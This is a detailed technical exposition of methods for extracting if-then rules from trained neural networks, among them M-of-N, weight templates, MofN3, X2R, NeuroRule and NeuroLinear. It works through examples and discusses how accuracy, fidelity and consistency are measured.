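Many of the rules for promoters kept their weights. One concerns a region about 35 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) before the point where the cell starts to copy the gene. It adds 5.1 for each of three nucleotides found in the right place and 3.1 for each of two others, then subtracts 1.9 for each of three unfavourable nucleotides and 3.1 for each of two more. The total must exceed 10. Two of the first three nucleotides give 10.2, which is just enough, but a single unfavourable one reduces this to 8.3 or less. The reader has to work out whether other favourable nucleotides make up the difference.

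A person can follow this arithmetic for one sequence but will struggle to see from the rule which sequences it accepts. Towell and Shavlik call the promoter rules "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than the network's 3,000 links. They also note that biologists already use something similar, called a weight matrix. They concede that a single SUBSET rule is often easier to understand than an M-of-N rule, but say their method is better because it leaves far fewer rules to read.

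### What the method costs

According to Towell and Shavlik, clustering takes time proportional to u × l², where u is the number of units and l is the average number of links into each. Testing the groups takes time proportional to n × u × l, where n is the number of training examples. Doubling the links per unit from 10 to 20 therefore makes clustering take four times as long and testing twice as long. It also multiplies the number of combinations in a full subset search by 1,024.

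They could not calculate how long retraining the biases would take, because it uses backpropagation. Retraining should be much faster than the original training, since only the biases change and the network usually has less than a tenth of its original links. Overall, they describe the method's running time as roughly cubic in the number of links per unit.

These estimates assume that the weights form a few groups, because the arithmetic in the third step and the simplification in the sixth both work through combinations of groups. Twenty links in two groups of ten have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. But if the 20 weights are all more than 0.25 apart, each link stays in its own group, and there are again more than a million combinations. The program can still test the groups on examples and leave the rule in its weighted form, but the result is then little better than a list of the unit's weights.

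### Why it needs a knowledge-based network

Weights tend to form groups in networks that KBANN has built from rules. Most links in these networks start with a weight near 4, −4 or zero, and the weights are still loosely clustered after training. Networks with random starting weights lack this initial pattern, and Towell and Shavlik wrote in 1991 that such networks violate the method's assumptions.

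The names that units take from the starting rules can also become wrong. This often happens when the starting rules lack a concept the problem requires, because training then tends to alter an existing unit to represent it. Towell and Shavlik thought the program should at least flag rules whose units had changed a lot, so that somebody could review them.

Adding spare hidden units to the network lets the named units keep their meanings, but it creates other problems. When Towell and colleagues tried this on a DNA problem, they had to label each new unit by the stretch of DNA it examined. Some of the new units were not reliably on or off, so the researchers had to gradually steepen those units' activation functions during training.

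The rules for these units were also full of double negatives. Training may produce a hidden unit that is active when a feature is present and has a positive link to the output, or an equivalent unit that is active when the feature is absent and has a negative link. Before extracting rules, Towell and colleagues therefore inverted every new unit with a negative bias. They reversed the signs of its bias and all its links, then adjusted the bias of the unit above to compensate. This made the rules easier to read without changing the network's answers.

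Towell and Shavlik also warned that they had tried the method on few problems, and that DNA sequences might suit it unusually well. Later researchers tried to make the method work on ordinary networks, mostly by changing how the network is trained.

### Training that pulls weights together

One way to get clustered weights is to reward clustering during training. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, the original motive was to improve performance on new cases, not to extract rules. Yann LeCun had shown that forcing some of a network's weights to be equal has this effect, but for most tasks nobody knows in advance which weights should be equal.

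In *soft weight-sharing*, the network learns this for itself. Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, add a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce. The penalty treats the weights as if they came from a mixture of several bell curves:

penalty = −λ × Σᵢ log( Σⱼ πⱼ × N(wᵢ; μⱼ, σⱼ²) )

Here wᵢ is a weight, and N(wᵢ; μⱼ, σⱼ²) is the height at wᵢ of a bell curve with centre μⱼ and width σⱼ. The share of weights belonging to that curve is πⱼ, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary error.

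A weight adds more to the penalty when it lies between curves than when it is close to the centre of one. If there are narrow curves centred on 0 and 4, training will push a weight of 3.7 towards 4 unless the move would substantially increase the error on the training examples. Training also adjusts the curves' centres and widths, so nobody has to choose the values around which the weights gather.

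Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, combined soft weight-sharing with the M-of-N method, which until then had worked only on knowledge-based networks. The extracted rules classified new cases better than the rules learned by C4.5, a decision-tree program, and Craven and Shavlik found them reasonably comprehensible. Soft weight-sharing makes the weights easier to group, but it does not give the hidden units meanings or names. Towell and Shavlik had expected it to reduce, but not remove, the need for a separate clustering step.

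The technique returned in 2017 for a different purpose, compressing networks, because weights that share a few values take up less storage.

### Weight templates

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer (1994) left the weights unchanged and looked for the M-of-N rule that best matched them. They used templates, which are the weights a unit would have if it computed a given rule perfectly. The extractor compares the unit's actual weights with a series of templates and returns the rule for the nearest one.

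They used inputs of 1 for true and −1 for false. In a template for "M of N", the N relevant links have a weight of p, or −p if the antecedent is negated, and all other links have a weight of zero. With exactly M antecedents true, the links supply M × p and take away (N − M) × p, which leaves (2M − N) × p. With one fewer true, the total is 2p lower. The template's bias is halfway between these totals:

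bias = (2M − N − 1) × p

For any choice of M and N, a short formula gives the p that brings the template closest to the real unit:

p = (S + c × real bias) / (N + c²), where c = 2M − N − 1

S is the sum of the absolute values of the N weights. The extractor then adds up the squared differences between the template's weights and bias and the unit's, and divides by the sum of the unit's squared weights and bias. Alexander and Mozer call the result the extraction error.

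Changing the inputs of the seven-link unit described earlier from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, without changing its behaviour, halves the weights to 3.1, 3.0 and 3.0 for the strong links and 0.5 or 0.6 for the weak ones, and the bias becomes −0.4. For the template "2 of 3", c is 0, so p is the average of the three strong weights, 3.03, and the extraction error is 4.8%. The next best template, "3 of 5", has an error of 27%. For this unit, templates therefore give the same rule as grouping, without any training examples.

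A unit with 10 inputs has 393,660 possible M-of-N rules, and one with 20 has more than 46 billion. Alexander proved that the extractor can ignore almost all of them. For each N, it only needs to consider the N largest weights, and the sign of the bias rules out about half the values of M. This leaves 30 templates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20. The shortcut depends on coding the inputs as −1 and 1, because inputs of 0 and 1 require many more templates.

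Some units do not compute a simple M-of-N rule, so Alexander and Mozer added templates for nested rules such as "A, or 2 of {B, C, D}". This raised the number of templates to 150 for 10 inputs and 1,250 for 20. The nearest template may still be a poor match, and a large extraction error is a sign of this. A small p suggests that the unit is not clearly on or off.

Alexander and Mozer tested the method on ordinary networks, with no starting rules. A typical rule set classified a breast tumour as malignant if at least 4 of 8 conditions and at least 3 of another 6 held. The conditions were simple comparisons, such as a thickness score above 3. The rules classified 95.2% of new cases correctly, compared with 95.8% for the networks. To get these results, Alexander and Mozer allowed only positive weights into the hidden units and briefly retrained the output unit after extracting the hidden units'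 rules.

On promoters, the rules were less accurate than the networks (87.6% against 94.2%), but they were very short. One extracted rule was that a sequence is a promoter if it has at least 5 of 13 listed nucleotides.

Alexander and Mozer doubted that rules with numerical weights were "completely symbolic", and printed one of Towell and Shavlik's rules, which has seven different weights, as an example. They expected Towell and Shavlik's older method to be more accurate but slower, and it needs the training examples. A template may be better for seeing roughly what a unit responds to, but the loss of nearly seven percentage points will probably matter to someone who plans to replace the network with rules.

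### MofN3 and weights of equal size

Rudy Setiono's method needs neither grouping nor matching, because it gives the links weights of equal size from the start. *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) calls it MofN3 and notes that it uses standard three-layer networks (input, hidden and output).

Setiono's *Extracting M-of-N rules from trained neural networks* (2000) also codes the inputs as −1 and 1. The network passes each weight between an input and a hidden unit through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Raw weights of 3 and −3, for example, become 0.995 and −0.995. Once the raw weights are large enough in magnitude, every link in effect has a weight of 1 or −1.

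M then follows from counting. Suppose that a hidden unit has N incoming links. A link with weight 1 stands for a plain antecedent and a link with weight −1 for a negated one. Each true antecedent adds 1 to the net input and each false one subtracts 1, so if T antecedents are true the net input is:

T − (N − T) = 2T − N

If the unit is active when its net input exceeds some threshold t, then the number of true antecedents, T, must be greater than (N + t)/2, and M is the smallest whole number above that value. For example, a unit with five links and a threshold of 0 needs more than 2.5 true antecedents, which gives the rule "3 of 5". With a threshold of 2, it needs more than 3.5, which gives "4 of 5".

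A unit with N links can have only N + 1 different net inputs, one for each possible number of true antecedents. A unit with 20 links therefore has 21 possible net inputs, compared with more than a million combinations of inputs. Setiono describes extraction from such a network as "trivial" and reports simple and accurate rules for datasets with thousands of cases and many attributes.

The drawback is that a hidden unit can no longer give one input more weight than another. A single ordinary unit can represent the earlier example with weights of 5.1 and 3.5, but a network whose hidden units only have weights of 1 or −1 has to spread the distinction over several of them. MofN3 also needs its special form of training from the beginning, so it can't be used to understand a network that is already in use. Weight templates can be used for this, though the result is approximate and the inputs must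 use the right coding.

Work on M-of-N rules continued after the early days of the field, although *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes them as forgotten since then. In *MofN rule extraction from neural networks trained with augmented discretized input* (2014), Setiono, Azcarraga and Hayashi added discretised versions of the inputs to the original ones, pruned the trained networks, and extracted rules from the remaining links. They found "surprisingly simple" and accurate M-of-N rules even where class boundaries were relatively complex.

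More recent designs build the logic into the network. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) train networks whose units perform "and", "or" and "not" operations, so the trained network already has the structure of if-then rules. They report that these networks learn relevant and readable rules from medical and industrial data. They also write that what traditional networks learn cannot be inspected, verified or extracted, but that claim is too strong for small networks like those in this section.

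## X2R: from a pruned network to a short list of rules

X2R is a program that generates if-then rules from a table of labelled cases. Liu and Tan (1995) introduced it as a simple, fast way to get rules from raw data, and tried it on small datasets such as one about playing golf. Because X2R does not use weights, it avoids the trouble the subset and M-of-N methods have when a unit's weights do not form a convenient pattern. But before X2R can be used on a network, somebody has to turn the network into a table whose columns each have only a few different values.

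Rudy Setiono, Huan Liu and Hongjun Lu developed a way to extract a short list of rules from a trained network at the National University of Singapore. They removed most of the network's links, reduced each hidden unit's activation to two or three values, and wrote rules for the simplified network. Setiono's MofN3 method came a few years later.

### How X2R generates rules

X2R goes through these steps:

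1. Divide any numeric columns into intervals.
2. Pick a case that no rule covers yet, and find the shortest set of conditions that fits this case but no case of another class. Make this set a rule.
3. Remove every case that the rule covers, and repeat from step 2 until no cases are left.
4. Group the rules by class, and delete any rule that a more general one in the same group makes unnecessary.
5. Choose a default class for cases that no rule covers.

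Kamruzzaman and Islam (2010), in *An Algorithm to Extract Rules from Artificial Neural Networks for Medical Diagnosis*, describe steps 2 to 5 in detail for REx, a later program with much the same design.

The golf data record the weather on 14 days and whether people played. Suppose the program starts with a humid, sunny day when nobody played. Neither condition is enough for a rule on its own, because people played on dry sunny days and on humid overcast days. The two conditions together fit only days when nobody played, so the rule is "if sunny and humid, then don't play". It covers three days, which the program removes. A similar rule, "if rainy and windy, then don't play", covers two more. People played on the remaining nine days, so a default of "play" covers them.

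The subset method also looks for sufficient sets of conditions, but its sets must guarantee the unit's output for every possible input, while those in X2R only have to be correct for the cases in the table.

Kamruzzaman and Islam use a greedy search to find the shortest rule, based on "first order information", which presumably means how well each condition separates the classes by itself. This is much faster than trying every combination, but it can miss a short rule whose conditions are only useful together. For example, if the class depends on whether two attributes match, neither attribute helps alone.

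Kamruzzaman and Islam call X2R's rules "perfect" because their error rate is no worse than the inconsistency rate of the data. Two cases conflict if they have the same value in every column but belong to different classes. If ten cases have identical values, and seven belong to one class and three to another, any rule that covers them will be wrong about at least three. In a table of 200 cases with no other conflicts, the inconsistency rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. A "perfect" set of rules has an error rate no higher than this on the table, but its error rate may be much higher on new cases. Wide intervals in step 1 can create conflicts that were not in the original data.

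The same researchers criticise X2R because its rules are order-sensitive. This can happen when a new rule only has to separate its case from the cases still in the table. Once the three humid, sunny days are removed, people played on every remaining day with light wind, so "if the wind is light, then play" would be an acceptable next rule. Applied on its own, that rule would be wrong about two of the removed days.

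### Training and pruning in NeuroRule

Lu, Setiono and Liu wrote *NeuroRule* (1995) for database researchers, who generally thought neural networks unsuitable for data mining because the rules were hidden in the weights. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (1995), Setiono and Liu argued that networks seemed less interpretable than decision trees only because nobody had a proper technique for interpreting them.

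NeuroRule starts with a network that has one hidden layer and probably more hidden units than it needs. The hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent, so their activations lie between −1 and 1, and the output units use the logistic function. Training minimises the cross-entropy error plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty for a link with weight w is:

penalty = ε₁ × βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε₂ × w²

The first part rises steeply near zero and then levels off at ε₁, so it works like a fixed charge for having a link at all. The second part keeps rising and discourages very large weights. In a successor to NeuroRule, Setiono and Liu, in *NeuroLinear*, set ε₁ to 0.1, ε₂ to 0.001 and β to 10. With these settings, the penalty grows as follows:

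| Weight | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.200 |

Raising a weight from 0 to 1 increases the penalty almost three times as much as raising it from 1 to 5, so training tends to produce a few large weights and many tiny ones. This penalty draws weights only towards zero, whereas soft weight-sharing draws them towards several common values.

The program then removes links. A small weight does not necessarily make a link unimportant, because the hidden unit it leads to may have a strong effect on the output. NeuroRule therefore multiplies the weight w of a link into a hidden unit by the weight v of the link from that unit to the output. It removes links that meet these conditions:

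- a link from an input to a hidden unit, if |v × w| ≤ 4η₂ for every output
- a link from a hidden unit to an output, if |v| ≤ 4η₂

Here η₂ is the largest change in an output that removing a link is allowed to cause. The factor of 4 appears because the slope of the logistic curve is never more than a quarter. Removing an input link changes the hidden unit's activation by at most |w|, which changes the output unit's net input by at most |v × w| and its activation by at most |v × w|/4. If the output was within η₁ of the right answer before the removal, it is within η₁ + η₂ afterwards, and it stays on the correct side of 0.5 as long as that sum is below 0.5.

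For example, if η₂ = 0.1, the limit is 0.4. Pruning then removes an input link of weight 0.5 if the hidden unit's strongest output link has weight 0.6, since the product is 0.3, but keeps it if that output link has weight 3.

This guarantee covers the removal of only one link, but the program removes many at once, and their effects can add up. The program therefore retrains the network after every round and checks its accuracy. If no link meets either condition, it removes the input link with the smallest product. Pruning stops when accuracy falls below a level the user has chosen. A higher level leaves more links and usually leads to more complicated rules.

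In *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks*, Setiono (1997) tested the penalty function on three standard problems. Many of the pruned networks had fewer links than those other researchers had reported for the same problems.

### From 17 links to four rules

The main example in Lu and colleagues is an artificial problem called Function 2, one of ten that Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues had devised for testing data-mining programs. Each case is an imaginary person with nine attributes, including salary, commission, age, education and make of car. A person belongs to group A in these circumstances, and otherwise to group B:

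| Age | Salary |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 60 or over | 25,000 to 75,000 |

NeuroRule replaces each numeric attribute with a set of true-or-false inputs, one per threshold. For a salary of 60,000, the inputs for 25,000 and 50,000 are true and the one for 75,000 is false. The nine attributes need 86 inputs, and one more, always set to 1, supplies the bias. With four hidden units and two outputs, the network should have 4 × (87 + 2) = 356 links, although Lu and colleagues give the number as 386.

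They trained it on 1,000 slightly noisy cases and pruned it for as long as its accuracy stayed above 90%. This left 17 links, three hidden units and seven inputs. Four of the inputs are salary thresholds, two are age thresholds, and one is true if the person receives any commission. Pruning removed all six irrelevant attributes, including education and car. The pruned network still classified 96.3% of the training cases correctly.

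Lu and colleagues call the procedure for extracting rules from this network RX. It first clusters each hidden unit's activations. The activation for the first training case becomes the centre of a cluster. Each later activation joins the nearest cluster if it is within a distance ε of the centre, and otherwise starts a new cluster. RX then replaces every activation with the average of its cluster and checks whether the network is still accurate enough. If not, it reduces ε and repeats the clustering.

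The clusters can depend on the order in which the cases are processed. With ε = 0.6, the activations 0, 0.5 and 0.9 form two clusters if 0 comes first, but only one if 0.5 comes first. The accuracy check detects when an order produces clusters that make the network much less accurate.

For Function 2, ε = 0.6 was small enough. Hidden unit H1 had three values (−1, 0 and 1), H2 had two (0 and 1), and H3 had three (−1, 0.24 and 1). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and RX calculates the network's output for each. The table gives the output for group A.

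| H1 | H2 | H3 = −1 | H3 = 0.24 | H3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Five of the 18 outputs are above one half. Lu and colleagues cover them with three rules and a default:

- If H2 = 0 and H3 = −1, then group A.
- If H1 = −1 and H2 = 1 and H3 = −1, then group A.
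- If H1 = −1 and H2 = 0 and H3 = 0.24, then group A.
- Otherwise, group B.

They remark that a table of this size can be checked by hand, and refer to X2R for generating rules from such tables. Larger networks would need a program, since ten hidden units with three values each have 59,049 combinations. A program might also do slightly better here by dropping the condition "H2 = 1", which is unnecessary because the answer is group A whenever H1 and H3 are both −1.

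RX next finds which inputs produce the hidden values that appear in these rules. Pruning has left H1 with only four incoming links, H2 with two and H3 with five, so even H3 has at most 2⁵ = 32 input combinations.

| Hidden value | Inputs that produce it |
|---|---|
| H1 = −1 | Some commission; *or* salary under 125,000, no commission and age 40 to 59 |
| H2 = 0 | Salary under 100,000 and age under 40 |
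| H2 = 1 | Salary at least 100,000; *or* age at least 40 |
| H3 = −1 | No commission; *or* salary at least 25,000 and age at least 60 |
| H3 = 0.24 | Salary at least 50,000, some commission and age under 40; *or* salary under 25,000, some commission and age at least 60 |

The last step is substitution. The rule "if H2 = 0 and H3 = −1, then group A" has one way of making H2 equal 0 and two ways of making H3 equal −1, so it becomes two rules:

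- If salary is under 100,000, age is under 40 and there is no commission, then group A.
- If salary is under 100,000, age is under 40, salary is at least 25,000 and age is at least 60, then group A.

Nobody is both under 40 and at least 60, so RX discards the second of these. To do this, it must treat the true-or-false age inputs as thresholds on a single quantity.

The next rule, for H1 = −1, H2 = 1 and H3 = −1, expands into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Four contradict themselves, and more general rules subsume another two, which leaves two. The third rule yields only one possible combination. The complete list is:

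1. If salary is under 100,000, there is no commission and age is under 40, then group A.
2. If salary is at least 25,000, there is some commission and age is at least 60, then group A.
3. If salary is under 125,000, there is no commission and age is 40 to 59, then group A.
4. If salary is at least 50,000 but under 100,000 and age is under 40, then group A.
5. Otherwise, group B.

These rules look quite different from Function 2, which does not use commission. In this dataset, people who earn at least 75,000 get no commission and everyone else gets some, so "no commission" means the same as "salary at least 75,000". If we replace the first condition with the second, the rules match Function 2 exactly, and rule 1 becomes unnecessary because rule 4 covers it.

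The rules could misclassify people in another database. For example, Rule 1 puts a 30-year-old who earns 30,000 and receives no commission in group A, but Function 2 puts that person in group B. The network probably makes the same mistake, but tests on the original kind of data could not reveal it because no such person occurs there. Anyone who reads the rules can see that the network relies on commission, which is a good example of why rules are extracted.

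The thresholds also made the problem easier. Lu and colleagues divided salary into steps of 25,000 and age into steps of ten years, and every boundary in Function 2 falls on the edge of a step. If group A had started at a salary of 60,000, no rule built from these inputs could have expressed that boundary.

For Function 4, in which the salary range also depends on education, NeuroRule extracted five rules. In a test of 1,000 cases, two of them correctly classified everyone they covered, while the other three were wrong about 6% to 18% of the people they placed in group A. Lu and colleagues attribute these errors to the pruned network, which was only about 91% accurate on the training data.

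### Numeric inputs and Chi2

NeuroLinear avoids choosing thresholds for numeric attributes in advance by feeding them directly into the network. It divides only the activations of the hidden units into intervals, using an algorithm called Chi2. Unlike the clustering in RX, Chi2 takes the classes of the cases into account.

Chi2 first gives every distinct activation its own interval. It then compares neighbouring intervals using the chi-squared statistic, which is small when they contain a similar mix of classes:

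χ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)² / Eᵢⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the number of cases in interval i that belong to class j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if class and interval were independent. It equals the size of the interval times the size of the class, divided by the total number of cases in the two intervals.

Suppose one interval contains 8 positive and 2 negative cases, and its neighbour contains 7 positive and 3 negative. If class were independent of the interval, we would expect 7.5 positive and 2.5 negative cases in each, so χ² is only 0.27. If the first interval instead contains 9 positive and 1 negative, and the second contains 2 positive and 8 negative, χ² is 9.9.

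The program merges the pair of intervals with the lowest value if that value is below a critical value and the merger creates no conflicting cases. It goes through the hidden units in turn, gradually raising the critical value, until any further merger would create a conflict. A hidden unit that ends up with a single interval does not help to separate the classes, so the program can remove it.

The ban on conflicts ensures that no two cases in the table have the same intervals but different classes, so X2R can find rules that classify every case correctly.

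### Two rules for heart disease

Setiono and Liu demonstrate NeuroLinear on medical records from Cleveland, where the task was to determine whether a patient had heart disease. After leaving out patients with missing values, they had 297 patients with 13 attributes each. They trained a network with four hidden units on 90% of these patients. Pruning left two hidden units and ten links, and the pruned network correctly classified 86.1% of the training patients and 80.0% of the others.

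Chi2 divided the first hidden unit's activations into two intervals and the second's into three. From the six possible combinations, X2R produced this list:

- If the second unit is in its highest interval, then negative.
- If the first unit is in its lower interval and the second unit is in its middle interval, then negative.
- Otherwise, positive.

To express these rules in terms of the patient, NeuroLinear can convert each interval of activations into limits on the net input, which is a weighted sum, as in Thrun's validity interval analysis. It therefore doesn't have to list combinations of inputs, as RX does. The first unit has a single link, from the patient's sex, and its activation is in the lower interval for women. The second unit has seven links, including two from numeric attributes, resting blood pressure and ST depression (measured by an electrocardiogram during exercise).

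After some rearranging, both rules amount to one test. A patient is negative if

blood pressure + 21.87 × ST depression ≤ threshold

The threshold is 53.95 for a man with none of the findings in this table, and each finding changes it.

| Finding | Change in the threshold |
|---|---|
| Patient is a woman | +36.12 |
| Typical angina (chest pain from the heart) | +138.20 |
| Chest pain that is not angina | +71.02 |
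| Scan shows none of the major vessels marked | +100.36 |
| ST segment slopes upwards during exercise | +65.93 |
| Angina during exercise | −47.83 |

For a man whose only finding is chest pain that is not angina, the threshold is 53.95 + 71.02 = 124.97. If his blood pressure is 120 and he has no ST depression, the rules classify him as negative. An ST depression of 1 raises the total to 141.87, so the rules classify him as positive.

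The rules give every patient without any of the other findings a positive diagnosis, whatever their measurements. Setiono and Liu interpret 53.95 as the threshold beyond which a man with no findings gets a positive diagnosis, but the lowest blood pressure in the data is 94, so every such man is beyond it. Every such woman is also beyond the women's threshold of 90.07.

### What linear conditions gain and lose

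The boundary for heart disease is a sloping line on a graph of blood pressure and ST depression. A rule with ordinary conditions, such as "blood pressure at most 120 and ST depression at most 0.2", describes a box, and as with Thrun's robot arm, it takes many such rules to follow the line closely. One linear condition describes the line exactly, which is partly why NeuroLinear produces fewer rules than a decision-tree program with similar accuracy.

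Linear conditions also show the size and direction of each finding's effect, which are difficult to see in a long list of ordinary rules. Each finding is worth a fixed number of points, so a doctor can see that typical angina counts for almost twice as much as other chest pain. A doctor can also see that typical angina makes a negative diagnosis more likely here, and would probably want to know why.

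However, applying such a rule requires a calculation. The heart-disease rules add blood pressure to a multiple of an electrical measurement, and the sum has no medical meaning. Setiono and Liu suggest writing a separate rule set for each combination of findings. They count 24 combinations but seem to have left out the scan of the vessels, which would double the number to 48. A count of "two rules and a default" does not convey this complexity. Alexander and Mozer had made a similar complaint about M-of-N rules that keep their weights.

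The problem gets worse with more hidden units. Hruschka and Ebecken (1998), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks in Data Mining Applications*, used a modified version of RX on a network that predicts diabetes from four attributes. Their single rule for diabetes tests eight weighted sums of those attributes, most of them against two separate ranges, so it would be hard to explain to a patient.

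A network with only two or three hidden units can give practical results. *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* applies NeuroRule and NeuroLinear to three real credit-scoring datasets and reports very concise rules with high accuracy.

### Later versions

After pruning, some hidden units still have too many incoming links for RX to list every combination of inputs. For each such unit, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trains another network to predict the unit's value. The new network takes the same inputs as the original unit and has one output for each of the unit's discrete values. The program trains and prunes it like the first network, then extracts its rules. If one of the new hidden units also has too many links, the program repeats the process.

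Lu and colleagues needed this for a genetic problem with 60 attributes, but not for most of their problems. Setiono reports reasonably compact and accurate rules for problems from molecular biology and signal processing. However, each new network only approximates the unit it replaces, so errors can build up from one level to the next.

Repeated pruning and retraining also takes time. In 2000, Setiono and Wee Kheng Leow published FERNN, a method that extracts rules without retraining the network. It measures how much information each hidden unit's activation provides about the class and keeps the useful units. For each of these, it finds the point that best divides the activations into two intervals and ignores links with small weights. It then writes rules for the two intervals in terms of the inputs on the remaining links. Setiono and Leow found the rules comparable in size and accuracy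 to those from a method that prunes and retrains.

REx tries to remove the dependence on order. Kamruzzaman (2010) describes its rules as "order insensitive", so that users need not apply them in sequence, but not all of the printed examples support this. For a small dataset about the seasons, one rule concludes that it is autumn if the trees are leafless, and another that it is winter if the temperature is low. Both apply on a cold day with leafless trees, so the answer depends on which one the user tries first.

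Rules can be applied in any order only if those with different conclusions never apply to the same case, or if there is some way to settle the conflict when they do. Removing covered cases from the table and grouping the rules by class ensure neither condition. The problem persisted after X2R and REx. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* lists imposed order among the shortcomings of most existing methods for learning rule sets.

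### Activations that the table does not cover

The main weakness of these methods is that they describe hidden units by the activations that occurred in the training data. When X2R works from a table of training cases, the table has no row for a combination of intervals that never occurred. The rules or the default still assign a class to a new case with that combination, and this class may differ from the network's answer. X2R's perfect score on the table does not measure these differences.

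RX is safer in this respect because it calculates the network's output for every combination of cluster values, including those that no training case had. The cluster values come from the training data, though, and a new case may fall between them. Suppose in the Function 2 network H1 has an activation of −0.45, while H2 is 0 and H3 is 0.24. The nearest cluster value for H1 is 0, for which the table gives an output of 0.18, which means group B. But the output unit's net input changes in proportion to H1, so at −0.45 the network's actual output would be just under 0.6, which means group A.

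The danger is small in that network because H1 depends on four true-or-false inputs. It can take at most 16 different values, and 1,000 training cases probably include nearly all that matter. With numeric inputs, activations are not limited to a few values. In the heart-disease example, the rules were exactly as accurate as the network on both sets of patients, but Setiono and Liu point out that this is not guaranteed, because the network's boundaries can be curved while the rules' boundaries consist of straight pieces.

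More training data helps only if the activations form clear groups. Hruschka and Ebecken found that the activations in their diabetes network overlapped heavily between patients with and without diabetes, and the eight-part rule was right in only 41% of cases. Always answering "no diabetes" would have been considerably better, since 65% of the people in the data did not have diabetes. The network itself was right in about 76% of its training cases and 83% of its test cases, so the extraction caused the rule's poor accuracy.

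They had similar but milder trouble with a network that distinguishes wet fog from dry fog at Rio de Janeiro's airport. The network classified 89% of cases of each kind correctly. The extracted rules classified 83.5% of wet fog cases correctly, but only 60% of dry fog cases.

For diabetes they then trained a smaller network with three hidden units and used a decision tree instead of clustering to divide the activations. The resulting rule has two linear conditions and was right in 76.3% of cases. Some of the improvement may be due to the smaller network. But a decision tree divides activations where this separates the classes, as Chi2 is also meant to do, while clustering only groups activations that are close together.

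## Measuring accuracy, fidelity and rule count

Hruschka and Ebecken judged their diabetes rules by accuracy, or how often the rules gave the correct answer. Accuracy is one of four criteria for extracted rules that Andrews and colleagues proposed in 1995. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls these criteria the field's prevailing framework. The other three are fidelity; *consistency*, which means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way; and *comprehensibility*, which depends on the number of rules and the number of antecedents in each.

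El Mekkaoui and colleagues still used these four measures in 2023 and added *completeness*, the share of cases that the rules cover. A default rule raises completeness to 100% without explaining anything, because it covers every case the other rules miss.

A low consistency score is hard to interpret because two networks with different random starting weights may disagree about some cases, and rules that describe them faithfully will then disagree too. The score also compares only the classes that the rules assign. In the Function 2 data, "no commission" and "salary at least 75,000" pick out the same people, so two rule sets could each use a different one of these conditions and still be perfectly consistent.

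### Which cases to use

The formulas for accuracy and fidelity differ only in what the rules' answers are compared with:

accuracy = (cases in which the rules give the true class) / (all cases)

fidelity = (cases in which the rules give the network's class) / (all cases)

Training examples are the least informative for measuring accuracy or fidelity, because the extraction method has usually used them. X2R fits its rules to them, and the M-of-N method uses them to decide which links to drop. The network also makes few mistakes on them, and if it makes none, accuracy and fidelity are equal. Towell and Shavlik nevertheless measured fidelity on training examples.

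Held-out cases, which played no part in training or extraction, are a better test. Craven and Shavlik used them for both measures when they tested TREPAN. But held-out cases normally come from the same source as the training cases and share their coincidences, such as the link between salary and commission in the Function 2 data. There may also be so few that a single case noticeably changes the score. In a test set of 30 patients, each patient accounts for more than three percentage points.

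Newly generated inputs can fill these gaps. A network can classify any input, so a fidelity test can include as many cases as the researcher wants, including combinations of values that never occurred in the data. Researchers usually can't measure accuracy this way, because nobody knows the true class of an invented patient.

The result of such a test depends heavily on how the inputs are generated. TREPAN, which generates inputs to build its tree, draws each feature separately according to how often its values occur in the training data. For Function 2, this would produce people who earn 100,000 and receive a commission, though the dataset contains none. Rules could lose fidelity because of cases that never arise. They could also gain it too easily, because a network would probably classify very little random DNA as promoters, and the single rule "never a promoter" would then agree with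 it almost every time.

### How accuracy limits fidelity

Suppose a network is right in 90 of 100 test cases and the rules extracted from it are right in 88. The rules' fidelity to the network depends on whether the two make the same mistakes, so similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. With only two classes, the rules and the network agree on a case when both are right or both are wrong.

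| Mistakes in common | Only the network wrong | Only the rules wrong | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 98% |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 88% |
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 78% |

The general limits follow in the same way. Let a be the network's accuracy and r the accuracy of the rules, so that their shares of mistakes are 1 − a and 1 − r. Disagreement is lowest when the smaller set of mistakes lies entirely inside the larger one. Only the difference between the two sets is then left, which is |a − r|. Disagreement is highest when the mistakes overlap as little as possible. If they do not overlap at all, it is (1 − a) + (1 − r), and fidelity is a + r − 1. If a + r is below 1, the mistakes have to overlap, but the correct answers need not. Disagreement can then reach a + r, which makes fidelity 1 − a − r. Together, these results give:

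|a + r − 1| ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − r|

If the network has accuracy a = 0.90 and the rules have accuracy r = 0.88, fidelity can be anything from 0.78 to 0.98. If the rules' mistakes were independent of the network's, we would expect a fidelity of 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.804, so a fidelity of 80% would be no better than chance. Similar accuracy therefore does not show that the rules describe the network.

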